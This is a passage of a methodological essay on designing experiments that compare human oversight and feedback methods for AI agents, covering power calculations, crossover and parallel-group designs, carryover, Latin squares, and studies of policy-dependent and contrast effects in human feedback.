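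To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, an experiment needs a standard error of about Δ/2.8. Solving for *N* gives roughly 31σ²/Δ² people for parallel groups and 16(1 − ρ)σ²/Δ² for a crossover. If Δ is half a standard deviation and ρ is 0.5, parallel groups need about 126 people and a crossover needs about 31. Small-sample corrections raise these to 128 and 34, the figures in the University of Geneva's *Advantages of within-subjects designs* (2023).

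The figure of 34 people depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's two scores. The crossover needs about 66 people if the scores are uncorrelated and about 16 if ρ is 0.8. Part of the reduction also comes from each person working for two periods. If people in the parallel groups also worked for two periods, using the same method in both, averaging their two scores would cut the requirement from 128 to about 98. The crossover would still need only about a third as many people. The often-quoted ratio of four to one is larger because it compares two periods of work per person in the crossover with one in the parallel groups.

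Researchers can raise ρ by asking more questions, because a short test measures ability imprecisely. Suppose overseers' true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between people, and one method adds 5 points for everyone.

| Questions per method | ρ | People needed, parallel groups | People needed, crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 338 | 130 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 134 | 28 |
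| 100 | 0.76 | 108 | 16 |

Longer tests help the parallel groups less than the crossover because they don't remove the differences between sharp and careless people. The crossover figures are optimistic, since some people probably gain more from a method than others. People also have more time to learn and tire over 100 questions than over 10, so lengthening the test changes what the experiment estimates as well as its precision.

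Small studies are risky with either design. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that a comparison in which each person experiences both conditions needs 52 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. With 30 participants, the chance is 49%. Brysbaert also warns against taking the expected effect from a small pilot, because pilot estimates vary widely. It is safer to set Δ to the smallest difference that would change which method a developer uses.

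### Poulton's warning and Greenwald's reply

The savings matter little if using one method changes how people respond to the next. In 1973 the psychologist E. C. Poulton warned generally against within-subject designs, in which each person experiences several conditions. Poulton argued that the range of conditions a person has experienced can alter the effect of any one of them, so researchers should ordinarily avoid these designs or back them up with results from separate groups.

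Habits formed under one oversight method can carry over to the next, which is a serious concern when each person uses every method. The carryover can also be stronger in one order than in the other, which is called asymmetric transfer. Li and colleagues say that a crossover is unsuitable when the first treatment changes the participant permanently, and give a vaccine as an example. An oversight method that teaches people how to judge may also change them permanently.

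People can also work out what the researcher is interested in. In Greenwald's example, a worker whose room keeps getting lighter and darker may start responding to a guess about the experiment as well as to the light. An overseer who uses a plain rating screen and then an elaborate debate interface could easily guess which one the researcher hopes will do better, and try harder with it.

Greenwald agreed that such effects occur but disputed Poulton's assumption that separate groups give the true answer against which to check everything else. Poulton had already conceded that people bring context from outside the laboratory, and Greenwald added that using a single condition also creates a context. In a reaction-time experiment, for instance, a signal might follow a warning after 0, 200, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. Both people who meet all four delays and people who meet only one form expectations.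 Those who meet all four in random order have to spread their attention, while those who always get the same delay learn exactly when to be ready.

Overseers may also adapt to the method they use. A person who reads AI-written critiques for every question may come to rely on them, and one who only clicks yes or no may stop looking for the details that a correction would require. A parallel-group study includes the effects of these habits because each person uses only one method.

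Context matters even more when people report how a method feels. According to *On the emergence of the in–out effect across trials*, people who experience only one condition judge it against a standard they already hold, while people who experience several can compare them. This may help explain why the two groups of people teaching robots in Hindemith and colleagues' study reported similar workloads, since each person had tried only one method. Letting people try both methods has a clear advantage if the aim is to learn which one they find harder.

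Greenwald's third reply was that a result applies to the outside world only to the extent that the experiment resembles it. People often meet both trustworthy and untrustworthy writers in a newspaper, so an experiment on credibility may be more realistic if each participant reads both. Patients do not normally receive two rival therapies for a phobia, so an experiment comparing such therapies should use separate groups. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls the implicit belief that separate groups are the natural default "designism".

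### How much repeated measurement changes the answer

Recent survey research has tested whether measuring people's answers repeatedly changes the estimated treatment effect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no significant difference between the effects estimated from repeated and single measurements, and many researchers then adopted repeated measurement. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the test in six experiments across three samples, with 13,163 American adults in total. They randomly assigned people to answer a question once or repeatedly.

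Repeated measurement gave a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Nine of the 18 resemble a crossover, because people answered two wordings of the same question. In those nine, the average effect fell by about 15%, from 0.117 to 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, though individual results ranged from a fall of 43% to a rise of 77%. Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement for most surveys, because they expect the gain in precision to outweigh the usual shrinkage.

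Whether that holds depends on the size of the study. Suppose that the target is the difference at first use and that a crossover is off by a fixed amount *b*. Its typical squared error is its variance plus *b*², while the parallel-group study has only its variance. Setting the two equal shows that the crossover is closer to the truth, on average, as long as

*N* < 2(1 + ρ)σ²/*b*²

With an effect of half a standard deviation, a shrinkage of 15% and a ρ of 0.5, the limit is about 530 people. It would fall to 48 if the crossover lost half of the effect. The shrinkage is probably larger than 15% for overseers, because they may spend an hour with a method and learn a good deal, while survey respondents spend seconds on each wording and learn no skill from it.

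### Whether real overseers will switch

Under Greenwald's test of realism, the right design depends on the job being studied. If contractors will use one rating screen for months, exposure to a rival method would contaminate the results, so Poulton's preference for separate groups is right. But a study in which each contractor makes only ten ratings would still be unrealistic, because it would measure how beginners perform. To compare methods across levels of practice, Greenwald recommends a mixed design in which each person uses one method and the researcher measures performance at several stages. Shahriari and colleagues did this with their four blocks. If people would learn from the tests themselves, the researcher can use more groups and test each only once, after a different amount of practice.

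Some analysts instead read a debate about one question, a critique about the next and nothing about a third. They will always carry habits from one method to another, so a study that prevents this measures a situation that never arises. Each participant in a study of such work should use all the methods and switch between them about as often as the analysts would, rather than use each method in one long block.

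In a third case, which is common in practice and fits neither side of the old debate, a team has used ratings for a year and its manager is considering preference comparisons. The manager wants to know how experienced raters' results would differ if they switched instead of carrying on. In Jiang and Ding's notation, with A for ratings and B for preferences, this difference is Y₂(AB) − Y₂(AA). A researcher can estimate it by taking people who already use ratings and randomly moving half of them to preferences. Newcomers would give the wrong answer because they have no rating habits to unlearn.

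Practical limits can override these considerations. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) used separate groups because anyone repeating its programming task would have learned from the first attempt, and designing even one suitable task had been hard.

### A decision rule

The design should follow from how overseers will work once the study is over.

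| Expected use | Target quantity | Design |
|---|---|---|
| A few judgements with one method | Difference at first use | Parallel groups, with little practice |
| One method for a long time | Difference after practice, or the average over a stated period | Parallel groups that practise for as long as the target requires |
| Several methods, with frequent switching | Difference while switching | Everyone uses every method, in random order |
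| Replacing a method already in use | Difference between switching and staying | Current users, with a random half moved to the new method |

If the table points to parallel groups but there are too few people for them, a crossover is a reasonable substitute when its likely bias is small. With 60 people, a standard deviation of 10 points and a ρ of 0.5, the crossover is the better choice by the formula unless its bias exceeds about 2.2 points. Because the confidence interval will not show the bias, the researcher has to argue before seeing the results that it is below that figure, by explaining why using one method should have little effect on later performance under the other.

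Liu and Zhang note that the first period of a crossover is still a valid parallel-group experiment, so researchers can always report it separately. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), in which people did the same task unaided, with paper instructions and with an AI guide, looks at first and repeated attempts separately. But if a study is small because it relies on the crossover's precision, its first period alone may easily miss a real effect. With 34 people, the first period has only about a 30% chance of detecting the half-standard-deviation effect that the full crossover would detect 80% of the time. Researchers would need 128 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect from the first period alone.

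## Ordering the methods: crossover designs and Latin squares

The first period of a crossover compares two methods fairly at first use, but it provides only half the data. Adding the second period makes the estimate more precise but also brings in after-effects from the method each overseer used first. A researcher can limit how much these after-effects distort the estimate by choosing the orders in which overseers use the methods.

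### What cancels in a two-method crossover

Suppose a random half of the overseers use A and then B, and the other half use B and then A. Let μ be the average score under B in the first period, *t* the true advantage of A, and *p* the period effect. Let λA be the points people gain in the second period from having used A in the first, and λB the points they gain from having used B.

| Sequence | First period | Second period |
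|---|---|---|
| AB | A: μ + *t* | B: μ + *p* + λA |
| BA | B: μ | A: μ + *t* + *p* + λB |

Subtracting the score under B from the score under A gives *t* − *p* − λA for the first row and *t* + *p* + λB for the second. The crossover estimate is the average of the two:

*t* − (λA − λB)/2

The period effect cancels because it counts against A in one row and in favour of A in the other. *Disadvantages*, from a Penn State statistics course, explains that carryover biases a crossover of this kind only if the two methods leave different amounts. The bias is −(λA − λB)/2. Liu and Zhang add that carryover can vary from person to person, as long as the averages for the two methods are equal.

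The overseers in the earlier example score 60% unaided, gain 8 points from method A and gain 6 points in the second period. Suppose A is debate, and people who start with it learn to spot misleading arguments, which adds 5 points when they later work alone. For people who start by working alone, that experience adds only 1 point when they later use debate.

| Order | First period | Second period | Apparent advantage of A |
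|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 60 + 8 = 68 | B: 60 + 6 + 5 = 71 | −3 points |
| B, then A | B: 60 | A: 60 + 8 + 6 + 1 = 75 | 15 points |

The crossover estimate is 6 points, while the first period alone gives the correct 8. A researcher who had everyone use A first would conclude that debate makes people 3 points worse, partly because debate had taught them something useful. An employer might count the 5 points from that learning as a benefit of debate, but in the crossover they lower debate's estimated effect.

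The two sequences also need equal weight. Cruz, Melo and Martinez (2023), in *CrossCarry*, describe a trial in Mali in which 60 schoolchildren had extra drinking water on the first day and 47 had it on the second. With groups of those sizes and no carryover, averaging everyone's difference in the original 60/8/6 example gives 7.3 points instead of 8, because more people used A in the first period, when scores were lower. Averaging within each sequence and then across the two removes this error.

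### Where unequal carryover comes from

Penn State gives the example of two educational tests, one of which teaches people more than the other. Oversight methods can also differ in how much they teach the overseer.

Zhu and colleagues' study of robot teaching gives an idea of the possible size. On the simulated arm, errors were 69% below the starting level with the arrows on and 51% below with them off, while people who never had arrows hardly improved. In a crossover comparing arrows with no arrows, those who started with arrows would therefore show an advantage of only about 18 percentage points, and those who started without them about 69. The average is about 44, so the crossover would miss more than a third of the benefit at first use. (This assumes that practising without arrows would not change how well people later used them.)

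At the other extreme, Jordan and colleagues found that repeated measurement weakened the effects in their survey experiments only slightly. If unequal carryover reduced an 8-point effect by 15% in a crossover, for example, the bias would be 1.2 points and the difference in carryover would be 2.4 points.

### When a biased estimate is closer to the truth

A crossover estimate biased by carryover can still be closer to the truth than an estimate from the first period alone. Suppose 64 overseers take part, scores under either method have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5. The standard error is then 3.75 points for the first-period estimate and about 1.9 points for the crossover estimate.

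The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias.

| Carryover difference | Crossover bias | Typical error, crossover | Typical error, first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 4 points | −2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 6.5 points | −3.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 points | −5 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

The crossover has the smaller typical error until the carryover difference reaches about 6.5 points. This limit is twice the bias that the earlier formula allows, because only half of the carryover difference becomes bias:

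2σ√(2(1 + ρ)/*N*)

With 640 overseers, the limit is only about 2 points, so the worked example's 4-point difference would make the first period the better choice.

Medical statisticians have often thought it implausible that carryover would be large enough to make a parallel-group design preferable to a crossover. Willan and Pater (1986), in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, compared the two designs for treatments that relieve a chronic disease without curing it. They concluded that in many situations the carryover would have to be substantial and is unlikely to exist. According to a formula that Willan gives in *Using the maximum test statistic in the two-period crossover clinical trial*, the crossover has more statistical power as long as the carryover difference is less than 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)) times the treatment effect. When ρ is 0.5, this limit equals the treatment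 effect.

In the worked example, the crossover has about an 89% chance of detecting that A is better, compared with 57% for the first period alone. But these figures assume that there is an effect to detect, and they don't measure how accurately its size is estimated. If A made no difference and the carryover difference were still 4 points, the crossover would produce a statistically significant difference about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Its 95% confidence interval would include the true value only about 81% of the time.

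The medical conclusion also depends on the treatment wearing off. A drug for nausea may wear off in a few days, but many oversight methods are meant to make people better at noticing mistakes, and that learning may last. A researcher who expects such learning should not be as confident in the conclusion as the medical statisticians are.

### Poulton's tracking experiments

Poulton's distrust of within-subject designs came partly from studies of equipment. In a tracking task, a person moves a lever to follow a moving target on a screen. A "true motion" display shows the target and the person's marker moving separately, while a "relative motion" display shows only the gap between them. Poulton held that true motion is always preferable, but in three experiments people did reliably better with relative motion under certain conditions.

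Poulton's explanation was that people who had used both displays confused the lever movements suited to each. Balancing the orders does not prevent this from biasing the comparison, because the confusion may hurt performance on one display more than on the other.

A second set of experiments compared types of control. With position control, the lever sets where the marker is, and with rate control, it sets how fast the marker moves. One experiment found that rate control, and a mixture of rate and position control, were reliably better than position control alone when the target moved most slowly. Poulton considered position control the more natural match for a true-motion display, and again suspected that people had transferred habits from one arrangement to another.

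Poulton's conclusion that each piece of equipment needs its own group of people goes further than this evidence supports. Confusion was only the probable cause of these results, and a researcher can attribute them to confusion only if they already know which display or control is better. Someone without that knowledge could read the same results as evidence that the best equipment depends on the task. To show asymmetric transfer directly, a researcher would have to compare people who use the same display after different earlier experience.

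The mechanism is still plausible for oversight. MacKenzie gives the example of keyboards with different layouts, where skill on one interferes with using the other, and recommends separate groups whenever asymmetric transfer seems likely. Some of this interference is avoidable. If the left-hand button means "correct" in one interface and "incorrect" in the next, people will make mistakes that have nothing to do with debates or ratings. It is easy to keep the buttons, scales and layout the same, but this won't stop people from carrying over what they have learned about the task.

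### Four groups instead of two

Even a large crossover can give an ambiguous result. The averages in the worked example (68, 71, 60 and 75) fit a carryover difference of 4 points. They fit equally well if there is no carryover, everyone gains 11 points from practice, and A's advantage shrinks from 8 points to 4 as people get better at the task. Greenwald warned that counterbalancing can fail in this way because a treatment may work differently at different levels of practice.

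If A's advantage really shrinks, the crossover's estimate of 6 points is an unbiased average of 8 and 4. Someone who wants to know the advantage at first use would still prefer the first-period estimate, but only because it measures that advantage.

Adding a group that uses A twice and another that uses B twice can separate the two explanations. The biostatistician Reed credits Balaam (1968) with this design, which has the sequences AA, AB, BA and BB. The second-period averages would be as follows.

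| Sequence | If carryover differs | If A's advantage shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 71 | 71 |
| BA | 75 | 75 |
| AA | 79 | 75 |
| BB | 67 | 71 |

The difference matters to an employer whose staff will stick to one method, because that employer needs to compare AA with BB. Under the first explanation, debate helps people now and what they learn from it helps them later, so AA and BB differ by 12 points. Under the second they differ by only 4, and the ordinary crossover's estimate of 6 is wrong for this employer in both cases.

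Guo and Deng (2015), in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, describe the same four groups for testing website features at Microsoft. They call this a "re-randomized" design. The researcher randomly assigns everyone to a method, then does so again halfway through, regardless of the first assignment.

The extra groups make the study less precise, because half the people never switch methods. With the 64 overseers from before, the best combination of both periods estimates A's advantage with a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the crossover and 3.75 for the first period alone. Unequal carryover doesn't bias this estimate, provided that A's advantage stays constant and carryover from a method is the same whichever method comes next.

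Measuring the carryover itself takes far more people. A study would need about 440 overseers for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in second-period scores between those who started with A and those who started with B. A small four-group study can therefore protect the estimate of A's advantage from carryover without revealing much about the carryover.

The assumption about carryover may also fail. Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects* distinguishes "simple" carryover, which depends only on the earlier method, from "complex" carryover, which also depends on the method that follows. For example, a habit of weighing both sides might help a person in the next debate but not when they work alone. With complex carryover, there are four amounts to estimate, one for each sequence, but the second period has only four averages, which also depend on practice and on the methods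 themselves. The researcher can still compare AA with BB, or AB with AA, but can't separate the causes of the differences.

Reed's alternative is to keep two methods and add a third or fourth period. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives four sequences that work well: ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. Across the four, each method follows itself as often as it follows the other, so simple carryover that lasts for one period cancels even if it is unequal. If the carryover is permanent, the bias is an eighth of the carryover difference, compared with half in the ordinary crossover. In the worked example that would be half a point instead of 2. But everyone has to work for four periods, which gives them more time to tire.

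### Latin squares for three or more methods

Four methods have 24 possible orders and five have 120, so small studies can't use them all. A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are methods. These are two Latin squares for four methods, with one order in each row.

| Cyclic square | Williams square |
|---|---|
| ABCD | ABDC |
| BCDA | BCAD |
| CDAB | CDBA |
| DABC | DACB |

In both squares, each method comes first once, second once, and so on, so the effect of practice cancels if practice adds the same amount under every method. The squares differ in which methods follow each other. In the cyclic square, the researcher makes each row by moving the first letter of the row above to the end. B then comes straight after A in three rows and comes first in the other, so no overseer goes straight from C or D to B. In the Williams square, each method directly follows every other method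 exactly once.

Suppose all four methods are equally good, but using A adds 5 points in the next period and using any other method adds 1. The first two columns of figures show how much this carryover inflates each method's average. The last two show the inflation if carryover never fades, so that people keep the gain from every method they have used.

| Method | Cyclic, one period | Williams, one period | Cyclic, permanent | Williams, permanent |
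|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 3.75 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

If carryover lasts one period, the cyclic square makes B seem to beat every other method by 3 points, only because most people used it straight after A. If carryover is permanent, the cyclic square falsely ranks the methods in the order B, C, D, A. With the Williams square, carryover affects B, C and D equally in both cases.

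The comparison with A is still biased in the Williams square, because A never benefits from its own carryover. It looks 1 point worse than the others if the effect lasts one period and 2 points worse if it is permanent. Penn State notes that, in general, this kind of balance removes the bias only when all the methods leave equal carryover. The advantage of the Williams square is that B also appears after C and D, which gives an analyst much better data for estimating carryover and adjusting for it. Repeating the last method in each row gives ABDCC, BCADD, CDBAA and DACBB. Each method then also follows itself once, so simple carryover lasting one period cancels without any adjustment.

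Designers usually ignore carryover that lasts longer than one period. Penn State's reasons are that it is normally negligible when the immediate carryover is negligible, and that the designs that handle it are cumbersome. Ignoring it is sensible for a drug that leaves the body, but less so for knowledge, which an overseer may keep for the whole session. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, also gave designs that balance any number of earlier treatments when the number of treatments is a prime or a power of a prime. With four methods, these designs need 12 orders instead of four.

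### Building a square, and the problem with odd numbers

MacKenzie gives a recipe for an even number of methods. The first row alternates between the start and the end of the list of letters, giving A, B, D, C for four methods and A, B, F, C, E, D for six. To make each later row, the researcher replaces every letter in the row above with the next one in the list, so A becomes B and, with four methods, D becomes A.

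The recipe works because every step along the first row is a different size. If we count forwards and wrap round from D to A, the steps in ABDC are one place from A to B, two from B to D and three from D to C. Moving every letter in the row forward by the same number of places keeps the steps the same but starts them from different letters, so across the rows each method immediately follows every other method exactly once.

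This recipe can't work for an odd number of methods. With five, for example, a row would need steps of one, two, three and four places. These add up to ten, which is twice round the five letters, so the row would end on the letter it started with, but each method may appear only once in a row.

The usual solution is to add a second square that contains each row of the first in reverse. Every method then directly follows every other one twice. Williams therefore needed *n* orders when the number of methods, *n*, was even, and 2*n* when it was odd. Three methods need all six possible orders. Cruz and colleagues describe a blood-pressure trial that used all six to compare two doses of a drug and a placebo, with two patients assigned to each order.

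The number of overseers should be a multiple of the number of orders, so a study of five methods needs 10, 20 or 30 people. Dropping a weak fifth method may be better than running an unbalanced study, since four methods need only four orders and each overseer works one period fewer.

### Rotating the questions

Overseers who have already answered a question under one method may remember it under the next, so each method usually needs its own set of questions. The sets will differ in difficulty. If method A is always used with a set that is 4 points easier, its score will be inflated by 4 points.

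With two methods and two question sets, the simplest remedy is to give everyone the easy set in the first period and the hard set in the second. The difference in difficulty then becomes part of the period effect and cancels when the methods are compared. But the researcher can no longer tell how much people learned. If the hard set lowers scores by 4 points, a practice gain of 6 points would look like a gain of 2.

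This arrangement can also imitate carryover. If debate adds 4 points on easy questions and 12 on hard ones, its advantage will triple in the second period even if nobody carries anything over. Rotating the sets solves both problems, at the cost of more groups:

- A with set 1, then B with set 2
- A with set 2, then B with set 1
- B with set 1, then A with set 2
- B with set 2, then A with set 1

A Williams square for four methods uses four orders, and combining each order with four rotations of the question sets gives 16 groups. A researcher with 20 overseers can't fill those groups evenly and would do better to give every overseer the same question set in each period, after using a pilot to make the sets about equally hard.

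Balancing the orders but leaving them out of the analysis also loses statistical power. Pollatsek and Well (1995), in *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research*, observed that researchers often do this. In the worked example, people's differences between A and B average −3 in one sequence and 15 in the other. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points within each sequence, treating all of them as one group raises the variance by 36%, and the study would need 36% more overseers to reach the same precision.

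### Four ways of advising an agent

Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, used a Latin square to compare ways for an agent to respond to advice. People with little or no machine-learning experience taught agents to get through a maze in the game Minecraft and find a character near its end. They pressed arrow keys to advise the agent and could see only part of the maze. Each person taught four agents:

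- The 1-Step agent moved one step in the advised direction.
- The 5-Step agent moved five steps unless the person interrupted with new advice.
- The Time Delay agent waited two seconds and then moved one step.
- The Probabilistic agent had a 60% chance of following the advice.

The first study had 24 participants and no hazards in the maze. The second had 30 participants and added water, which ended the attempt if the agent entered it. Srivastava and colleagues don't show which Latin square they used. In a cyclic square, the same agent would have come straight after the frustrating Probabilistic agent for three quarters of the participants. The groups in the second study can't have been equal in size, because 30 is not a multiple of four.

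In the first study, people gave less advice to the agents they taught in the later half of the session, except to the Probabilistic agent. The effect of order therefore seems to have depended on the method, and a Latin square can't balance that away. Averaging over the orders hides how the comparison between the Probabilistic agent and the others changed during the session. The published analysis has terms for method and order but not for their interaction, so it doesn't test whether this pattern could be due to chance.

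The printed statistics for order also appear to contain an error. The table gives an *F* of 0.25, which would mean that order mattered less than expected by chance, but a p-value of 0.0026, which indicates a clear effect. *F* is the variation due to a factor, per degree of freedom, divided by the leftover variation. For method, the variation is 4,118 over three degrees of freedom, or about 1,373, and the printed *F* is 5.91, so the leftover variation must be about 232. For order, the variation is 2,147 over one degree of freedom, and dividing this by 232 gives an *F* of about 9.2, which fits the p-value.

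The value 0.25 also appears for order in the table of how many steps the agents took, where it agrees with the other figures, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong table.

Both p-values for advice in the first study imply about 250 residual degrees of freedom. Analyzing one average per person per agent would leave fewer than 70. The researchers apparently counted each training attempt as a separate observation, although attempts by the same person tend to be alike, so the evidence for an order effect is weaker than the p-value of 0.0026 suggests. In the second study, the effect of order on advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

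Srivastava and colleagues attribute the fall in advice to fatigue or disengagement, and suggest that the Probabilistic agent's unreliability kept people engaged. Practice could also explain the fall, because someone who knows the maze may need fewer instructions to get an agent through it. In the first study, order had no detectable effect on the agents' steps, their reward or the training time, which is what we would expect if people gave less but better advice. However, with only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

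Participants also decided when to stop training each agent, either because it was good enough or because they were too frustrated to go on. Some may have reached their third agent after a few attempts and others after many, so participants at the same position in the Latin square could differ in practice and tiredness. Stopping early could also have produced the exception for the Probabilistic agent. If people usually gave less advice as they trained an agent, but gave up on this one after a couple of attempts, its average would include only the early attempts, when they gave the most advice. A fixed number of attempts per agent would have ruled out that explanation.

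## When the agent changes too

In the worked examples so far, overseers change but the agent they judge does not. In many studies, the agent also learns from each round of feedback, and its new behaviour changes how the overseer responds in the next round. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the same loop in language models. Developers collect people's preferences between answers, fit a reward model that predicts those preferences, and train the language model to score well on it. If they repeat the process, people in the second round compare answers that the first round helped to produce.

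A small early difference between two methods can grow. Suppose that some overseers train a cup-stacking robot with ratings and others train one with preferences. After ten minutes, the robots trained with ratings drop one cup in ten, and those trained with preferences drop five in ten. The ratings group now has to spot rare, slight mistakes, while the preferences group still sees frequent, obvious ones. If the ratings group becomes less consistent, the cause could be the method or the harder job of judging a better robot.

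### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action by what the agent did before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told the workers that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

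After each step, participants moved a slider between punishment (−50) and reward (50), with zero for doing nothing. The dog's behaviour followed a script. Its first two runs were bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group, and its third was alright for everyone. The researchers compared the three groups' feedback on the first step of the third run, a step that was identical for all of them.

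| Dog's first two runs | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. The group whose dog had been bad differed reliably from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other. Tiredness can't explain this, because all three groups rated the step at the same point in the session. Everyone had also seen examples of a good dog, so the group whose dog had been bad didn't praise the detour simply because they knew of nothing better.

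MacGlashan and colleagues call feedback policy-dependent when it depends on the agent's policy, meaning its current rule for choosing actions, as well as on the action itself.

### Why praise fades

A quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage function, gives a rough account of this behaviour:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual. *V*(*s*) is the expected total if it behaves as usual from *s* onward. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

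Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a bad dog, which normally gets 0, and −4 for a good dog, which normally gets 10.

The advantage function also predicts that praise will fade as the agent learns. If an agent chooses an action worth 10 with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing, its average result is 10*p*, so the good action has an advantage of 10(1 − *p*). The advantage is 9 when the agent chooses the action one time in ten, 1 when it does so nine times in ten, and 0 when it always does. An overseer who stops giving praise may therefore be satisfied rather than tired. Researchers who measure engagement by the amount of praise could wrongly conclude that overseers are least engaged by the method whose agents learn fastest.

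The theory doesn't fit the dog experiment perfectly. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet it received the lowest average feedback of the three groups. Perhaps people were annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of correction. The difference between the alright and good groups could also be due to chance.

### TAMER and COACH

Two well-known algorithms reflect this disagreement about what a rating means. A TAMER agent learns to predict the rating each action would receive and picks the action with the highest prediction. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), TAMER implicitly assumes that ratings depend only on the quality of the action, not on the agent's current policy. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced, treats a rating as an estimate of the advantage. It makes an action more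 likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one.

TAMER and COACH respond differently when praise fades. Suppose an overseer first gives an action 4 points and later, when the agent does it reliably, only 1. TAMER's prediction for the action falls towards 1, and if another action has a prediction of 2, the agent may switch to that one. With COACH, the single point still makes the original action more likely.

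MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to train it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder and to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rapid rewards for staying still. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one reward for staying, it drove forward.

They also tried to teach the robot five behaviours with each algorithm. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the other two, which the trainer built up from smaller parts.

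One of the paper's co-authors trained the robot every time and deliberately let praise fade, the style of training COACH was designed for. The comparison shows that COACH can work with a skilled trainer who uses this style, and the ball-and-cylinder case convincingly explains why TAMER can fail with it. But there was only one trainer, who knew both algorithms, so the comparison can't show which would work better for people in general. Another difference between the algorithms also contributed to the result. COACH let the trainer reward a long series of past actions at once and TAMER did not, so MacGlashan and colleagues expected TAMER to fail on one of the behaviours.

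### A strong agent makes the next one look worse

People may also judge an agent against a different agent they saw earlier. In this contrast effect, a judgement shifts away from whatever came before. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports six randomised trials that looked for the effect, with 150 people in each. Participants watched videos of agents playing the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider or Breakout and rated each agent from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent).

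All participants rated an average agent, which scored about half as much as the best available one. One group first watched a video of a weak agent, which had about a tenth of the top score, and another first watched a strong one. A comparison group saw the average agent first. In all three games, people rated the average agent higher after a weak agent and lower after a strong one than the comparison group did (p < 0.01 in each case). The first two groups saw the average agent second, but a general effect of viewing order would have moved their ratings in the same direction.

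The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the task or the game. The group sizes in their results add up to 658, so they lost about a quarter of the 900 participants. They asked the screening questions before showing any videos, so the exclusions shouldn't have favoured one group.

Three Pong trials tested when the effect is weaker. When the score was visible, people still rated the average agent higher after seeing a weak one, but the drop after a strong one was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.069). The other two trials used better target agents, from later in training. The contrast effect remained with an agent 60% of the way through training, but there was no reliable overall effect at 80% (p = 0.24), when the target was almost as good as the strong agent.

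### Why a crossover is likely to suffer

A crossover experiment that compares training methods is especially prone to contrast effects. Each overseer watches an agent improve during the first period, then starts again with an untrained one, which looks worse the better the first method worked.

Suppose the researcher asks people to rate their finished agents. People who see only one agent would give it 4 out of 5 if it was trained with method A and 3 if it was trained with method B. Contrast raises an agent's rating by half a point if the previous agent was worse and lowers it by half a point if the previous agent was better.

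| Order | First agent | Second agent | Apparent advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 4 | B: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B, then A | B: 3 | A: 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 1.5 |

The crossover gives 1.5 instead of 1 because using A lowers the next rating while using B raises it. Varying the order doesn't remove the bias that this unequal carryover causes in a two-method crossover.

If the researcher scores the agents instead, the direction of the bias is harder to predict. An overseer with high standards might correct more of the second agent's mistakes or give it too little praise to start learning.

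Overseers can also carry a teaching strategy over to later demonstrations. Hou and Eiben (2025) found this in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, a study of 26 people who taught a simulated robot arm to push a cube past an obstacle. Participants first chose their own ten demonstrations. The robot then requested ten more, using one of two algorithms. The new algorithm moved from easy starting positions to hard ones, while a rival algorithm, EARLY, requested demonstrations where the robot was most uncertain. Afterwards, participants again chose their own demonstrations, first for the same task and then for a version with an extra obstacle.

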